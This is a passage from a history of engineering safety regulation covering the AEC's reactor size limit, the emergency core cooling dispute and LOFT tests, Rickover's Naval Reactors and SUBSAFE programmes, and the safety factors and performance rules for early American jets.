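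The average review of a construction permit application lengthened from about a year to more than 18 months. Industry blamed excessive caution. An industry audience gave Craig Hosmer, a member of the Joint Committee, a standing ovation when he suggested, half in jest, that the ACRS be abolished. Peter Morris, who ran the licensing division, said his staff could finish an uncontested case in seven months if it ever received a "perfect application", but it never had. The growing size of the plants also lengthened reviews, because each larger design raised questions that the previous one had not settled.

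General Electric agreed to add the new flooding system to the third Dresden reactor and to the second, which was already being built. Owners of other unfinished plants also agreed to improve their emergency cooling. The staff told owners of older working plants, some of which had "virtually no" emergency cooling, to make studying the problem their top priority. General Electric asked whether better emergency cooling might justify relaxing the requirements for equipment meant to limit an accident's effects. Clifford Beck, by then the AEC's deputy director of regulation, advised the commissioners that plants needed both.

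Staged approval therefore worked partly as intended, because owners could still add pumps and pipes to a half-built plant. Enlarging the containment or changing the foundation to catch melted fuel would have been much harder.

### The limit of 1973

On 5 March 1973 the AEC limited applications for new reactors to plants of no more than 3,800 megawatts of heat, or about 1,300 megawatts of electricity. The staff study behind the decision, reprinted in the AEC's *Programmatic Information for the Licensing of Standardized Nuclear Power Plants* (1974), explained that proposed plants had grown from about 600 megawatts of electricity in 1965 to 1,250 in 1972. Each increase had brought design changes, and the staff had spent much effort making sure that safety did not slip. Manufacturers also had little reason to standardize their designs while plants kept getting bigger. In May the AEC's *Power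 Levels of Water-Cooled Nuclear Power Plants* (1973) put the limit into formal guidance and said that it should stay until engineers had enough experience with large plants.

A revised version that December, in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's collection of guides, extended the limit to all reactor types and kept it in place until at least January 1979. The AEC promised to examine the operating history of large plants before allowing anything bigger, and to give two years' notice.

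The AEC was short of reviewers and experience, and a fixed ceiling of 3,800 megawatts helped with both without requiring anyone to estimate the chance of an accident. The AEC had not found that larger reactors were unsafe. But manufacturers' designs had already reached the ceiling when it was set, and the first plants of about 1,100 megawatts were only then starting up, so a reactor below the limit could still be larger than any with an operating history. A lower ceiling in 1966 would have done far more to keep approvals close to experience, though it would also have slowed the boom that the AEC had spent a decade trying to start.

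## The dispute over emergency core cooling

By the end of 1967 the safety of large plants depended mainly on the emergency core cooling system (ECCS), the tanks, pumps and pipes that would refill the core after a large pipe broke. No power reactor had ever had such a break, and nobody had tested an ECCS on a working nuclear core.

### One minute of a loss-of-coolant accident

In a pressurized-water reactor, the most common American type, pumps drive water through the core at about 150 times atmospheric pressure, which keeps the water liquid at around 600°F. Reviewers assumed a complete break in one of the large pipes that return this water to the reactor.

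The best timings come from LOFT, the AEC's long-delayed Loss-of-Fluid Test in Idaho. It was a small working reactor with a dummy pipe that operators could "break" by opening fast valves. *Analysis of LOFT Loss-of-Coolant Experiments L2-2, L2-3, and L3-0* (Leach and Linebarger, 1979) gives the sequence of events in a May 1979 test.

| Seconds after the break | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.06 | The pressure has dropped far enough for the hottest water to start boiling |
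| 1 | The hottest fuel rods lose contact with liquid water and start to heat up |
| 1.7 | The control rods are fully in |
| 5 | The hottest cladding peaks at about 1,185°F |
| 8.5 | The whole core has briefly cooled again |
| 14 to 16 | High-pressure pumps, then pressurized tanks, start injecting water |
| 29 | Low-pressure pumps join in |
| 35 | Water has filled the space below the core |
| 40 | Steam and water have stopped rushing out of the break |
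| 55 | Water covers the core |

Engineers call the first 40 seconds of a loss-of-coolant accident the blowdown. During normal operation, the center of a fuel pellet is much hotter than its surface. Once the water is gone, the heat stored in the pellet spreads into the metal cladding within seconds. After that, the decay of fission products keeps heating the fuel.

The pressurized tanks, called accumulators, need no pumps or electricity. Gas pushes their water out as soon as the reactor's pressure falls below their own. The water must fill the bottom of the vessel before it rises through the core, and as it rises it makes steam that cools the fuel above.

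The ECCS has to finish this job before the cladding is badly damaged. Hot zirconium, the main metal in the cladding, reacts with steam. The reaction adds heat, produces hydrogen that can burn or explode, and leaves the metal brittle. If the rods shatter, the fuel can collapse into a heap that water can't flow through.

### Why engineers had to calculate

Since nobody would wreck a commercial plant as a test, manufacturers relied on computer programs that divided the reactor into blocks and calculated, moment by moment, how much water, steam and heat passed between them. The programs' formulas for boiling and heat transfer came mostly from small laboratory experiments.

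LOFT was supposed to check these programs. The AEC had conceived it in 1963 as a single experiment in which the core would melt, but changed its purpose in 1967 to testing emergency cooling. The contractor, Phillips Petroleum, planned the first tests with nuclear fuel for 1971, but they didn't begin until December 1978.

Walker gives several reasons for the delay up to 1971. Redesigning LOFT for its new purpose almost stopped construction for two years. Phillips managed the project badly, and the AEC insisted on very strict quality standards for a test reactor. Milton Shaw, who ran the AEC's reactor development division, gave priority to the fast breeder. Spending on water-reactor safety research fell from more than $30 million a year in the mid-1960s to about $23 million between 1968 and 1971, just as companies were ordering dozens of large water-cooled plants.

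Manufacturers didn't think they needed the results. Theodore Rockwell, who led an industry task force on safety research, objected to planning for a pipe that breaks completely and instantly, because "things don't break that way". He may well have been right about how pipes break, but the AEC had chosen this accident as a severe test that would cover lesser ones, so it still had to know whether the cooling would work. In 1967 Raymond Fraley, executive secretary of the ACRS, wrote that it was hard to say how much margin, "if any", the safety systems had.

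### The semiscale tests

While LOFT was under construction, engineers in Idaho ran smaller experiments known as semiscale. They tested emergency cooling four times in November and December 1970. They heated a model core with electricity, let the water escape through a simulated break and injected emergency water. The core was 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor.

About 90 percent of the emergency water flowed out through the break without reaching the core because high-pressure steam in the vessel blocked it. In February 1971 the contractor, by then the Idaho Nuclear Corporation, reported that its preliminary analysis indicated "little or no cooling by the emergency coolant".

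The model was smaller than a power reactor, and its internal channels were markedly different. It also had only one cooling loop, while commercial plants had two to four, so emergency water in the model had fewer ways to get past the steam to the core. A 90 percent loss in the model therefore didn't mean that a real plant would lose 90 percent.

But the analysts had not foreseen the result, and they used the same kind of programs to predict how real plants would behave. The tests therefore damaged confidence in the calculations more than in any particular cooling system. One of the scientists told a reporter that they felt fairly sure they could flood a core, but "we can't quantify the margin of safety we have".

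At about the same time, Oak Ridge National Laboratory found that cladding was weaker than manufacturers had said. Industry experiments had indicated that overheated rods would swell by no more than 60 percent, but Oak Ridge found they could swell by more than 100 percent, enough to obstruct the flow of water. Manufacturers said cladding would survive any temperature up to 2,700°F. In the Oak Ridge tests, it became significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500°F or 35 minutes at 1,950°F. A temperature limit alone was therefore not enough, because time at high temperature also mattered.

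### Keeping it quiet

Harold Price, the AEC's director of regulation, set up a task force under his technical adviser, Stephen Hanauer, to review the calculations. Price wanted no public discussion until it reported. Hanauer soon learned that the contractor had taken the semiscale apparatus apart to build a better one and had no money to reassemble it. Eight of the twelve researchers doing supporting work for LOFT in Idaho were about to lose their jobs.

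The AEC was under pressure to license plants faster. Five applications were ready for a decision, dozens more were coming, and some regions were short of electricity. The agency did not tell Congress's Joint Committee about the tests until two committee members heard of the problem on a visit to Idaho. The *Washington Post* reported the story on 26 May 1971, and the AEC issued a press release the next day.

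The AEC's secrecy did a lot of harm because it undermined a reasonable technical case. The semiscale model was crude, other cooling experiments had gone well, and the agency could make plants run at lower power while it investigated. After months of silence, people had less reason to believe these points. Walker observes that critics could now ask why the AEC was licensing plants if it still needed safety research. Federal budget officials had for years used the licensing to question whether the research was necessary.

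On 19 June 1971, before Hanauer's group had finished, the AEC issued interim criteria. After a loss of coolant, the calculated cladding temperature could not exceed 2,300°F, and no more than 1 percent of the cladding could react with steam or water. The ECCS also had to cool the cladding before it turned brittle. Because of the semiscale results, manufacturers had to assume that all the emergency water injected during the blowdown, a quarter to a third of the supply, missed the core. The AEC assumed that the rest would reach the core once the pressure had fallen.

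Some plants would have to lower their peak power to meet the criteria, since a reactor that produces less heat has cooler fuel in an accident. Early estimates put the reduction at 7 or 8 percent for two Turkey Point reactors in Florida and 2 percent for Indian Point's second reactor. Shaw thought the criteria too conservative, but reactor manufacturers did not find them unreasonable. The timing was mainly political, since the Joint Committee was about to hold hearings on licensing and the AEC wanted to reassure the boards that ruled on individual plants.

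### The hearings of 1972 and 1973

The Union of Concerned Scientists, founded in 1969 to oppose the misuse of technology in the Vietnam War and the arms race, said in a report that July that emergency cooling was likely to fail. The group offered no new data, but it explained the problem in terms reporters could use and called for a halt to new operating licences. Three months later it attacked the criteria, arguing that the 2,300°F limit was too high, that the computer programs were inadequate, and that the AEC had simply assumed the core would keep its shape.

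Some of the AEC's own experts had similar doubts. Members of Hanauer's task force disagreed about whether the programs were reliable. William Cottrell, who directed nuclear safety work at Oak Ridge, told the agency that his staff doubted a 2,300°F limit would always prevent brittle cladding. In December 1971 the board considering Indian Point's second reactor said it did not know enough about emergency cooling to grant the licence.

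Opponents of other plants could now raise the same issue case by case, so the AEC called a single hearing to settle it for all the plants. According to *Seventies*, an online history of reactor safety research, the hearing took 135 days over a year and a half and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. The testimony was often bitter, and the AEC often got bad headlines. Articles in *Science* alleged that Shaw's division had moved money from water-reactor safety to the breeder and had barred safety researchers from talking directly to the regulatory staff.

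In 1973 the AEC's new chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, took water-reactor safety research out of Shaw's division and pushed for a large increase in the research budget. *Seventies* treats the end of the AEC as the last result of the dispute. That probably gives the dispute too much weight, since Congress was also reorganizing energy research after the 1973 oil embargo. But the hearing almost certainly did not help the AEC's reputation.

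### The rule of 1974

The final rule, published in January 1974, became section 50.46 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It set three numerical limits on what an owner's calculation could show:

- The cladding may not get hotter than 2,200°F, which is 100°F lower than the interim limit.
- Oxidation may not consume more than 17 percent of the cladding's thickness at any point. This takes account of time as well as temperature, because the oxide layer keeps growing for as long as the metal is hot.
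- The reaction may not produce more than 1 percent of the hydrogen that would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted. Twenty tonnes of zirconium would make about 880 kilograms of hydrogen, so for a core with that much cladding the limit is about 9 kilograms.

The owner also had to show that the core would keep a shape that water could cool and that cooling could continue as long as the fuel needed it.

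Appendix K to Part 50 set out how to do the calculation. Engineers had to start with the reactor at 102 percent of its licensed power and add 20 percent to a standard estimate of the heat from fission products. They had to subtract from the reactor's water all the emergency coolant injected while steam might be sweeping it out of the break. Once a patch of cladding had lost proper contact with liquid water, they could not assume that the efficient boiling of normal operation resumed there during the blowdown, even if their computer program showed that it would. They also had to assume the most damaging single failure in the emergency equipment.

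A rough calculation shows how much the extra 20 percent matters. A reactor of 3,000 thermal megawatts still gives off about 106 megawatts half a minute after shutdown, according to McCullough's formula. With no cooling, this would heat a core with roughly 110 tonnes of fuel and cladding by 5 or 6°F per second in an average rod, and perhaps 10°F per second in the hottest rods. If the hottest cladding starts at 1,800°F and stays dry for 30 seconds, it gains 300°F and peaks at 2,100°F. With 20 percent more heat, it gains 360°F and peaks at 2,160°F, and the extra 60°F takes up more than half of the remaining margin below the limit. The effect could be larger in a full calculation, because hotter cladding also reacts faster with steam.

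These assumptions were deterministic, which suited a regulator that didn't trust anyone's best estimate but also meant that nobody could say how large the resulting margin was.

### What LOFT measured

LOFT's first simulated pipe break with nuclear fuel in the reactor took place on 9 December 1978, when about 70 American power reactors already had licences. The hottest cladding reached only about 960°F. After five or six seconds, well before any emergency water arrived, the fuel cooled sharply, which the prediction had not shown.

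The same thing happened in the second test, in May 1979, which used fuel as heavily loaded as in a typical power plant. *Quick-Look Report on LOFT Nuclear Experiment L2-3* (Reeder, 1979) compares the peak temperature, about 1,185°F, with calculations by several groups. Most of these were between 90 and 215°F too high, and a model of the conservative kind used in licensing predicted a much higher peak still. Only an experimental version of a code called TRAC predicted the early cooling.

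Leach and Linebarger attributed the cooling to a change in flow at the break. About three seconds after the rupture, hot water from the core reached the broken pipe and began to turn to steam. A mixture of steam and water carries much less mass through an opening than cooler water does, so the loss from the break fell suddenly. Because the main pumps were still driving water in through the other pipes, more water entered the vessel than left it for a couple of seconds, and the surplus rushed up through the core.

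This was good news only if the pumps kept turning. In June 1982 the LOFT team shut them off within a second and disconnected the flywheels, which normally keep the pumps spinning after the power fails. The peak temperature was almost 300°F higher than in 1979, at nearly the same fuel loading. A more severe test used British licensing assumptions, with heavier fuel loading and less emergency water. *Review of LOFT Large Break Experiments* (Modro, Aksan and colleagues, 1989) gives the results of both tests.

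| Test | Peak heat output of the fuel (kilowatts per metre) | Pumps | Calculated peak | Measured peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2-3, May 1979 | 39 | Left running | About 1,275 to 1,400°F in most calculations | 1,185°F |
| L2-5, June 1982 | 40 | Cut off almost at once | 1,490°F | 1,480°F |
| LP-LB-1, British assumptions | 52 | Cut off almost at once | About 1,700°F, calculated after the test | 1,810°F |

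Even the highest of these temperatures was 390°F below the rule's limit. Modro and colleagues also found that only a small part of the emergency water bypassed the core, so the behaviour that had started the dispute in 1971 was mostly a peculiarity of the semiscale apparatus.

There are some reasons for caution about the LOFT results. LOFT had about 1,300 fuel rods, compared with 39,000 in a commercial plant, and they were less than half as long. The thermometers attached to the cladding cooled it slightly, and as late as 1989 researchers had not agreed on how much to correct the readings. Leach and Linebarger argued that a full-size plant would behave like LOFT, because a calculation for the Zion plant in Illinois closely matched the LOFT measurements. This match is weaker support than it seems, because they used a model that they had adjusted to fit the first LOFT test, and it then failed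 to predict the early cooling in the second. The tests with the pumps cut off are better evidence of a margin, since those results didn't depend on the pumps.

### Sound or lucky

The AEC was right to distrust the calculations and to combine several pessimistic assumptions. Its assumption about lost water exaggerated the problem, and it refused to count on a cooling effect that turned out to be real, but both errors were on the safe side, as the AEC intended. In 1988 the NRC allowed owners to use realistic calculations instead, provided they estimated the uncertainty, and some owners used the margin this freed to run their reactors at higher power.

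But the AEC could not have known in 1974 that the margin was this large. Most of the programs had missed the early cooling, a process that, like the steam explosion at SPERT-I, was not predicted, and it happened to help. In the British-style test, a calculation using the measured starting conditions still gave a temperature about 110°F too low. An owner who relied on a best estimate, with no pessimism added, could have underestimated the danger. The method was sound, but the AEC was fortunate in the test results, because it had already licensed dozens of plants before anyone tested the method on a working core.

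The rule required owners to analyse breaks of different sizes, but the hearings and LOFT's early tests were mainly about a break in the largest pipe. In a small break, the reactor loses water over minutes or hours, so operators have time to intervene and may do so incorrectly. The pressure may also stay too high for the accumulators to open.

On 31 May 1979, two months after the accident at Three Mile Island, the LOFT team opened a relief valve on top of the pressurizer, the tank that controls the reactor's pressure. Operators normally use the water level in this tank to judge whether the reactor has enough water. Leach and Linebarger report that the gauge read full from 73 seconds to nearly 24 minutes after the valve opened, although steam had formed in the pipes leading from the reactor. The gauge also read too high because it did not correct for the water's temperature. None of the computer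 programs accurately predicted the pressure over the whole test.

A crew that trusted such a gauge might turn off the emergency pumps to avoid overfilling the system. Even LOFT's operators had trouble judging how well the core was cooled. After the main part of the June 1982 test, they tried to hold the water level just above the core, using thermometers mounted higher up in the vessel. Those thermometers showed no problem until about 370 seconds, but part of the core had been inadequately cooled since before 200 seconds. The 1974 rule required engineers to allow for the failure of one part of the emergency equipment, but not for operators switching the equipment off.

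## The Naval Reactors programme and safety through organisation

Hyman Rickover, an engineering officer, started the US Navy's reactor programme, known as Naval Reactors, in 1948 and led it until 1982. The Navy began running reactors in 1953, and Rickover considered the training of their operators at least as important as anything else in the programme. Rickover (1979), in *Statement of Admiral H. G. Rickover, USN*, explained his methods to a House subcommittee two months after the Three Mile Island accident. He recalled that his engineers had to write their own standards, design guides and codes for a submarine reactor because none existed when they began.

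### One office in charge

Rickover held posts in both the Navy and the AEC. His Navy post gave him authority over the ships' reactors, and his AEC post gave him authority over the laboratories that developed them. He told the subcommittee that if different officials had run research, construction, training and repair, nobody would really have been responsible. He said that Congress had consistently backed this arrangement but that the Navy and the Defense Department had not.

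The programme's conflict of interest was, on paper, worse than the AEC's, because one office designed the reactors, approved them and supervised their operation. But Rickover had no licence applicants to please, and he could not blame another agency for a bad reactor. His office was also responsible for its reactors until disposal. *Occupational Radiation Exposure from U.S. Naval Nuclear Plants and Their Support Facilities* (Mueller, Caskey and Bradford, 2026) lists among the programme's values a duty to manage "an unforgiving technology from cradle to grave". The programme puts its clean-up liabilities at $6.5 billion, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Naval reactor office could save billions partnering with EM, but risk involved* (2026).

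### A submarine reactor in the desert

Before the first nuclear submarine, Nautilus, went to sea, Rickover's engineers built a full-size copy of its power plant inside a section of submarine hull in the Idaho desert. The plant started up in March 1953. That June the crew ran it for about four days without a break, long enough to have crossed the Atlantic. Some equipment malfunctioned during the run and some of the engineers wanted to stop, but Rickover kept it running because he preferred to find any serious weakness on land.

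Harvey Brooks of the ACRS later wanted a prototype for the Fermi 1 breeder for much the same reason. But the shipyard had laid Nautilus's keel nine months before the Navy's prototype reactor started, so a basic flaw would have been expensive.

The second prototype, General Electric's sodium-cooled reactor in the steel sphere at West Milton, did reveal a basic flaw. Its steam equipment leaked, as did the equipment on the submarine Seawolf, which had the same kind of plant. Rickover gave up on sodium and had Seawolf's reactor replaced with a water-cooled one by 1960. Meanwhile, PRDC was building its own sodium-cooled reactor near Detroit.

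Rickover described his other design rules to the subcommittee. His engineers designed for the worst credible circumstances and did not rely on statistics about probable ones. They chose materials with a known history and kept systems simple, with little automatic control. They made the reactor stable enough that the crew did not have to act immediately when an expected disturbance occurred.

He wanted these margins in the design from the start. He argued that designers who left them out would later have to compensate with complicated equipment, which would make the plant less reliable. He also warned against relying too much on systems for coping with accidents. Owners of the large power stations of the 1960s had moved partly towards such reliance when they added more emergency cooling.

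### A burst pipe and a hundred tons of shielding

In September 1954 a small steam pipe burst during dockside tests of Nautilus, before its reactor had started. The design called for seamless pipe, but the shipyard had installed welded tubing of a kind meant for handrails. The yard's records did not show where else the wrong tubing had gone, so Rickover had all the suspect piping replaced. The submarine first sailed under nuclear power in January 1955.

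NASA (2003) studied the programme and found inspectors asking the same questions that the yard could not answer in 1954. They pick a critical component and ask who installed it, who inspected the work, what metal it is made of and where the test results are. They need no accident record for this, because they are checking whether the part in the ship is the one the designers specified.

Rickover was equally stubborn about specifications. People often pressed him to make submarines smaller and lighter by cutting the radiation shielding. He calculated that removing 100 tons of it would make a typical submarine only 2 percent lighter but would raise the crew's exposure tenfold. The average operator received about a tenth of a rem in 1978, so the change would have raised the average to about 1 rem, still well below the programme's limit of 5 rem a year. Mueller and colleagues note that the programme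 had adopted that limit in 1967, 27 years before the federal limit was lowered to the same figure. Rickover still refused to cut the shielding, because he wanted exposure as low as he could reasonably get it.

By 2003 the programme had a formal procedure for such decisions. One of its two laboratories sent headquarters a written recommendation for a change, including any dissent. An engineer at headquarters drafted a reply and sent it to every section it affected, with a pink copy for the director. Engineers who could not agree wrote down their objections, and the director decided. The reactor safety section had the same say as the others but no veto, because the programme's leaders wanted the engineer who wrote the reply to stay responsible for safety.

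NASA contrasted the Navy's approach with its own on the Space Shuttle. The Navy set requirements that engineers could meet, then changed or relaxed them as little as possible. NASA set requirements that were closer to goals, expected some designs to miss them, and had managers sign waivers for those that did. A waiver can be reasonable, but a manager who signs many may find it harder to notice an unsafe one.

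### Operators and small faults

Rickover interviewed every officer who applied. Candidates needed good grades and also had to convince him that they could take charge of a reactor at sea. Those he accepted trained for a year before joining a ship, with six months in a classroom and six at a working prototype reactor. At one prototype, officers stood at least 180 hours of training watches and spent 70 percent of that time at posts other than the supervising officer's, including those of the enlisted sailors they would command.

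Rickover would not train beginners on simulators, because an instructor could undo any mistake by resetting a switch. That was probably too strict. Trainees need to feel that their mistakes matter, but instructors can use a simulator to stage accidents that nobody would risk on a real reactor.

Captains wrote to Rickover regularly about problems with their plants and the training they had given. Crews also had to report faults. In the system NASA described, the people involved in an event met quickly to establish the facts without assigning blame. They then traced the event to procedures, materials, people or design, and someone later checked whether the remedy had worked. The same study compared naval alarm systems, which designers limited to alarms that an operator had to act on, with those at Three Mile Island, where more than 50 alarms were already active before the accident and another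 100 went off as it began.

By 1991 the programme's nine land prototypes had produced about 12,000 fault reports. Auditors from Congress's General Accounting Office read more than 1,700 of them and found mostly blown fuses, loose wires and mistakes in training. After a 14-month review of the laboratories and prototypes, they told Congress they had found no significant deficiencies.

These reports partly made up for the missing accident record. Rickover could not use them to estimate how often a core would melt, but they showed which parts and procedures failed, and engineers could correct a fault on every ship before it combined with another. The method depends on honest reporting. In 2007 the Navy discovered that sailors on the submarine Hampton had skipped required checks of the reactor's water and falsified the records.

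### Outside review and Shippingport

The ACRS and the AEC's regulatory staff, later the NRC, also reviewed the safety of new naval designs. Rickover cited this as an independent check, but it was limited because neither body licensed naval reactors and the Navy classified the safety reports. NASA found no other regular outside review of reactor safety.

Rickover's office also built a civilian power station. In 1953 the AEC gave it the job of developing the Shippingport reactor, with Westinghouse as the main contractor. The Duquesne Light Company supplied the site and the turbine plant and ran the station under Rickover's supervision. The station produced 60 megawatts of electricity, at several times the cost of power from coal. Its designers put uranium oxide pellets in zirconium-alloy tubes, the combination most power reactors use today.

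The civilian industry adopted much of this technology but did not copy the organisation. A utility bought its reactor from a manufacturer, hired its own operators and answered to a separate regulator. No single official could stop the work at every stage, as Rickover could.

### What the record counts

In May 1979 Rickover reported more than 1,800 reactor-years of operation and said that there had never been an accident involving a naval reactor. He did not define "accident", but he seems to have meant one that damaged the fuel. The summary of a 1976 Joint Committee on Atomic Energy hearing, *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program*, states that no accident or casualty had damaged the fuel, and in the Navy a casualty includes an equipment failure. The count of zero therefore leaves out thousands of lesser faults, which the programme recorded separately.

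By July 2003 the programme had accumulated more than 5,400 reactor-years and still had no reactor accident. The total had grown by about 150 a year since 1979, close to the number of reactors in service for much of that time (Rickover had 153 in 1979). The programme therefore seems to count every year a reactor is in service, including time in port with the reactor shut down.

A record of 5,400 reactor-years without an accident supports, by the rule of three, a rate of no more than about one accident in 1,800 reactor-years. The Navy has since run roughly 100 reactors for another 22 years. If those years were also free of accidents, the bound is about one in 2,500. This is a very good record, but it is far too short to demonstrate the one-in-a-million goal that AEC staff adopted in the 1960s, so the case for the programme has to rest partly on its methods.

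### Thresher

On 10 April 1963, soon after a long stay in the shipyard, the submarine Thresher sank off New England during a deep dive, killing all 129 people aboard. The Navy's court of inquiry thought that a pipe joint had probably failed in the engine room and that spray from the leak had damaged electrical equipment, shutting down the reactor. The crew tried to surface by blowing air into the ballast tanks, but moisture probably froze in the air pipes and blocked them. Bruce Rule, a former acoustic analyst for naval intelligence, later argued from underwater recordings that an electrical failure had stopped the reactor before any flooding. On either account, the reactor's protective shutdown cut off power when the crew needed it to surface.

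The programme does not count the sinking of a nuclear-powered ship as a reactor accident in itself. Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender (2026), in *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships*, explain that seawater cools the fuel and corrodes its cladding by only a few millionths of an inch a year, so the fission products should stay inside. This is a fair measure of danger to the public, but it means a ship could be lost with all its crew without changing the reactor record.

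Thresher had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During the shipyard stay, inspectors had tested 145 of them with ultrasound, and 14 percent fell below the standard. At that rate, about 400 of the 3,000 would have been substandard, but the yard did not test the rest before the ship sailed. The handrail tubing on Nautilus had been the same kind of problem, but the response there was the opposite. Rickover told Congress that the loss of Thresher reflected the Navy's whole approach to designing, building and inspecting ships, and could not be blamed on one bad joint.

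Reactor discipline had therefore not spread to the rest of the submarine. The Navy had lost 16 submarines outside combat since 1915 and had almost no record of reactor accidents, yet it controlled the reactor more strictly. Learning from the submarine losses required someone with enough authority to act on them.

The Navy set up the SUBSAFE programme within months. It covers only the equipment that keeps water out and lets a submarine recover from flooding. The builder must have documents proving that the material and workmanship of each critical part meet the specification. Auditors check these documents before the Navy certifies the submarine to dive to its full depth. NASA noted that SUBSAFE divides authority more than Naval Reactors does. A manager in charge of building or repairing submarines must get the agreement of a separate engineering office, so no one person controls both cost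 and technical standards.

Since 1963 the Navy has lost one submarine at sea, the Scorpion, in 1968. It did not have full SUBSAFE certification, and nobody has established why it sank. Better designs and a smaller fleet must account for part of the improvement, but a fall from 16 losses in less than fifty years to one in more than sixty is strong evidence that SUBSAFE helped. It also suggests that safety did not require concentrating power in one office, as Rickover did. Documents can be false, though, and in 2021 a metallurgist at an American foundry admitted to three decades of faking strength tests on steel for submarine hulls.

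### Whether others could copy it

Joseph Hendrie, the chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, wrote to Rickover in June 1979 that his account of operator training was "most interesting and helpful". Drilling Contractor's *Learning from a zero-incident industry* offers the Navy's principles to oil companies. NASA's team, which began its work in 2002, called Naval Reactors a world-class "high reliability organization" and recommended that NASA strengthen its independent engineering and safety offices. The shuttle Columbia broke up while the team was still working. By then Naval Reactors had spent seven years teaching its staff about the loss of the shuttle Challenger, while NASA had no comparable recurring course for its project managers.

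NASA's praise is imperfect evidence because its team learned about Naval Reactors mostly from a few days of meetings with the programme's staff, and the programme's own director of reactor safety signed for the accuracy of the account. Most of the technical requirements were classified, so outsiders could not check whether they were as conservative as the Navy said. The General Accounting Office's review is better evidence because its auditors had free access to staff and records, but the review covered laboratories and prototypes, not the ships.

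Sceptics can also point out that naval reactors are far easier to cool after shutdown than those in large power stations. An hour after shutdown, a reactor of 100 thermal megawatts, somewhat larger than those in the early submarines, gives off about 1.4 megawatts of heat by McCullough's formula, compared with 41 for a large power station. NASA made a similar point about its own comparison with the naval programme, noting that naval reactors are designed to fail slowly, while a shuttle can fail in seconds. But naval reactors are harder to run in other ways. They have to withstand battle shock and change power quickly, and a submerged crew cannot fall back on another power station.

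Money and military rank also helped. Rickover could delay a warship to replace its pipes, and he could remove an operator whom a private employer might have had to keep. The programme's main contractors were paid their costs plus a fixed fee, with no bonus for finishing early. A power company competing with coal plants could not easily have matched these conditions, although it could have reported small faults and traced its materials.

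In hindsight, the weakest objection is that everything depended on Rickover himself, because most of the 3,600 reactor-years between 1979 and 2003 came after he had left. President Reagan preserved the programme's structure by executive order, Congress later put it into law, and each director now serves for eight years.

Rickover thought civilians could run reactors safely, and answered "Absolutely, sir" when asked about it in his last testimony to Congress (Atomic Insights, *Admiral Rickover’s Final Testimony to Congress*). In 1983 the company that owned Three Mile Island asked him to assess the subsidiary that would run the plant's undamaged reactor. He concluded that the subsidiary's managers had the competence and integrity to run it safely (Rickover, 1983, *Rickover's Assessment of Three Mile Island*).

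Rickover did not believe that others could borrow his methods one at a time. He told the House subcommittee about an admiral whose conventionally powered ships kept breaking down, and who asked for a copy of the procedure that Naval Reactors used to identify faulty equipment. Rickover said the procedure did not solve the admiral's problem. SUBSAFE suggests that he was too pessimistic, since it adopted the insistence on proof without the single chief. However, the Navy built SUBSAFE with its own money and authority, and only after 129 people had died.

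## Design margins and performance rules for the first American jets

Rickover's engineers had to write their own standards, but the officials who certified the first American jets already had rules for propeller airliners. The Civil Aeronautics Board's *Civil Air Regulations Part 4b* (1954) applied to every transport aircraft whose maker had applied for a type certificate since November 1945, and its subjects ranged from stalling speeds to fires in baggage compartments. The Board then amended its sections on structure, handling and engine installation to suit jets and turboprops. By 1957 it considered only the performance rules still unsuitable. Those rules, then almost twelve years old, governed how much runway an aircraft needed and how steeply it had to climb.

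### The factor of 1.5

The limit load is the largest load structural engineers expect an aircraft to meet in service, and the structure has to carry it without harmful permanent bending. The ultimate load is 1.5 times as large, and the structure has to hold it for at least three seconds without failing, according to SKYbrary's *Ultimate Load*.

Part 4b set the limit load for a heavy transport aircraft pulling up sharply at 2.5 times the aircraft's weight, according to Ebner's *The Problem of Structural Safety with Particular Reference to Safety Requirements* (1957). An early version of the Boeing 707 could weigh up to 243,000 pounds in flight with its flaps up, according to the Federal Aviation Administration's *Type Certificate Data Sheet No. 4A21* (1973). At that weight, its limit load was 607,500 pounds and its ultimate load was 911,250 pounds, or 3.75 times its weight.

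Nobody derived the 1.5 factor of safety from a calculation of risk. Ebner describes American flight tests of the early 1920s in which a fighter pulling out of a dive reached about 8g, eight times the force of gravity. Fighter designers then adopted ultimate loads of up to 12g, which is 1.5 times 8g. Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, find no single origin for the factor. The US Army Air Corps introduced it in 1930, at first only for tails, and made it a formal design requirement in 1934. By then engineers had noticed that aircraft with roughly this margin were flying safely.

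A designer who used the factor on a jet was therefore relying on the record of propeller aircraft. The factor also means little without the limit load it multiplies. German rules applied a factor of 1.8 to a smaller limit load, and the resulting load for very heavy aircraft was 3.6 times the weight, slightly below the American 3.75. Ebner calls such numbers empirical, with hardly any physical significance.

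Engineers have disagreed about what the margin is for. Ebner wanted it to cover errors in the expected loads, stress calculations, metal strength and part dimensions. Zipay and colleagues, who worked on spacecraft structures at NASA, reserve it mainly for loads above the limit, the extra bending these cause, and parts slightly thinner than the analysis assumed. They say it does not excuse bad analysis or faulty manufacture. Their rule is safer because any margin used up by a mistake is no longer available for excess loads. If a mistake leaves a part 20 percent weaker than calculated, the part fails at 1.2 times the limit load, and most of the protection against a violent gust is gone.

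Jets did meet such gusts. A Boeing 720 broke up in a thunderstorm over Florida in 1963. That November, a DC-8 lost an engine in a dive after hitting turbulence, but its crew recovered at 5,000 feet and landed. In 1966, a 707 broke up near Mount Fuji in turbulence well beyond its design limit.

### The performance rules of 1957

The Civil Aeronautics Board issued new performance rules for jets and turboprops in July 1957 as SR-422, *Turbine-Powered Transport Category Airplanes of Current Design*. The Board admitted that operating experience with these aircraft was limited, and it expected to improve the rules as new designs went through certification.

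The biggest change was to account for variations in air temperature. Part 4b had tied its minimum climb rates to a standard temperature, 59°F at sea level. Hot air is thinner, so jet engines produce less thrust in it and wings need more speed to produce the same lift. SR-422 required manufacturers to establish take-off and climb performance at every temperature in which the aircraft would operate, and airlines to limit take-off weight according to the temperature at the time.

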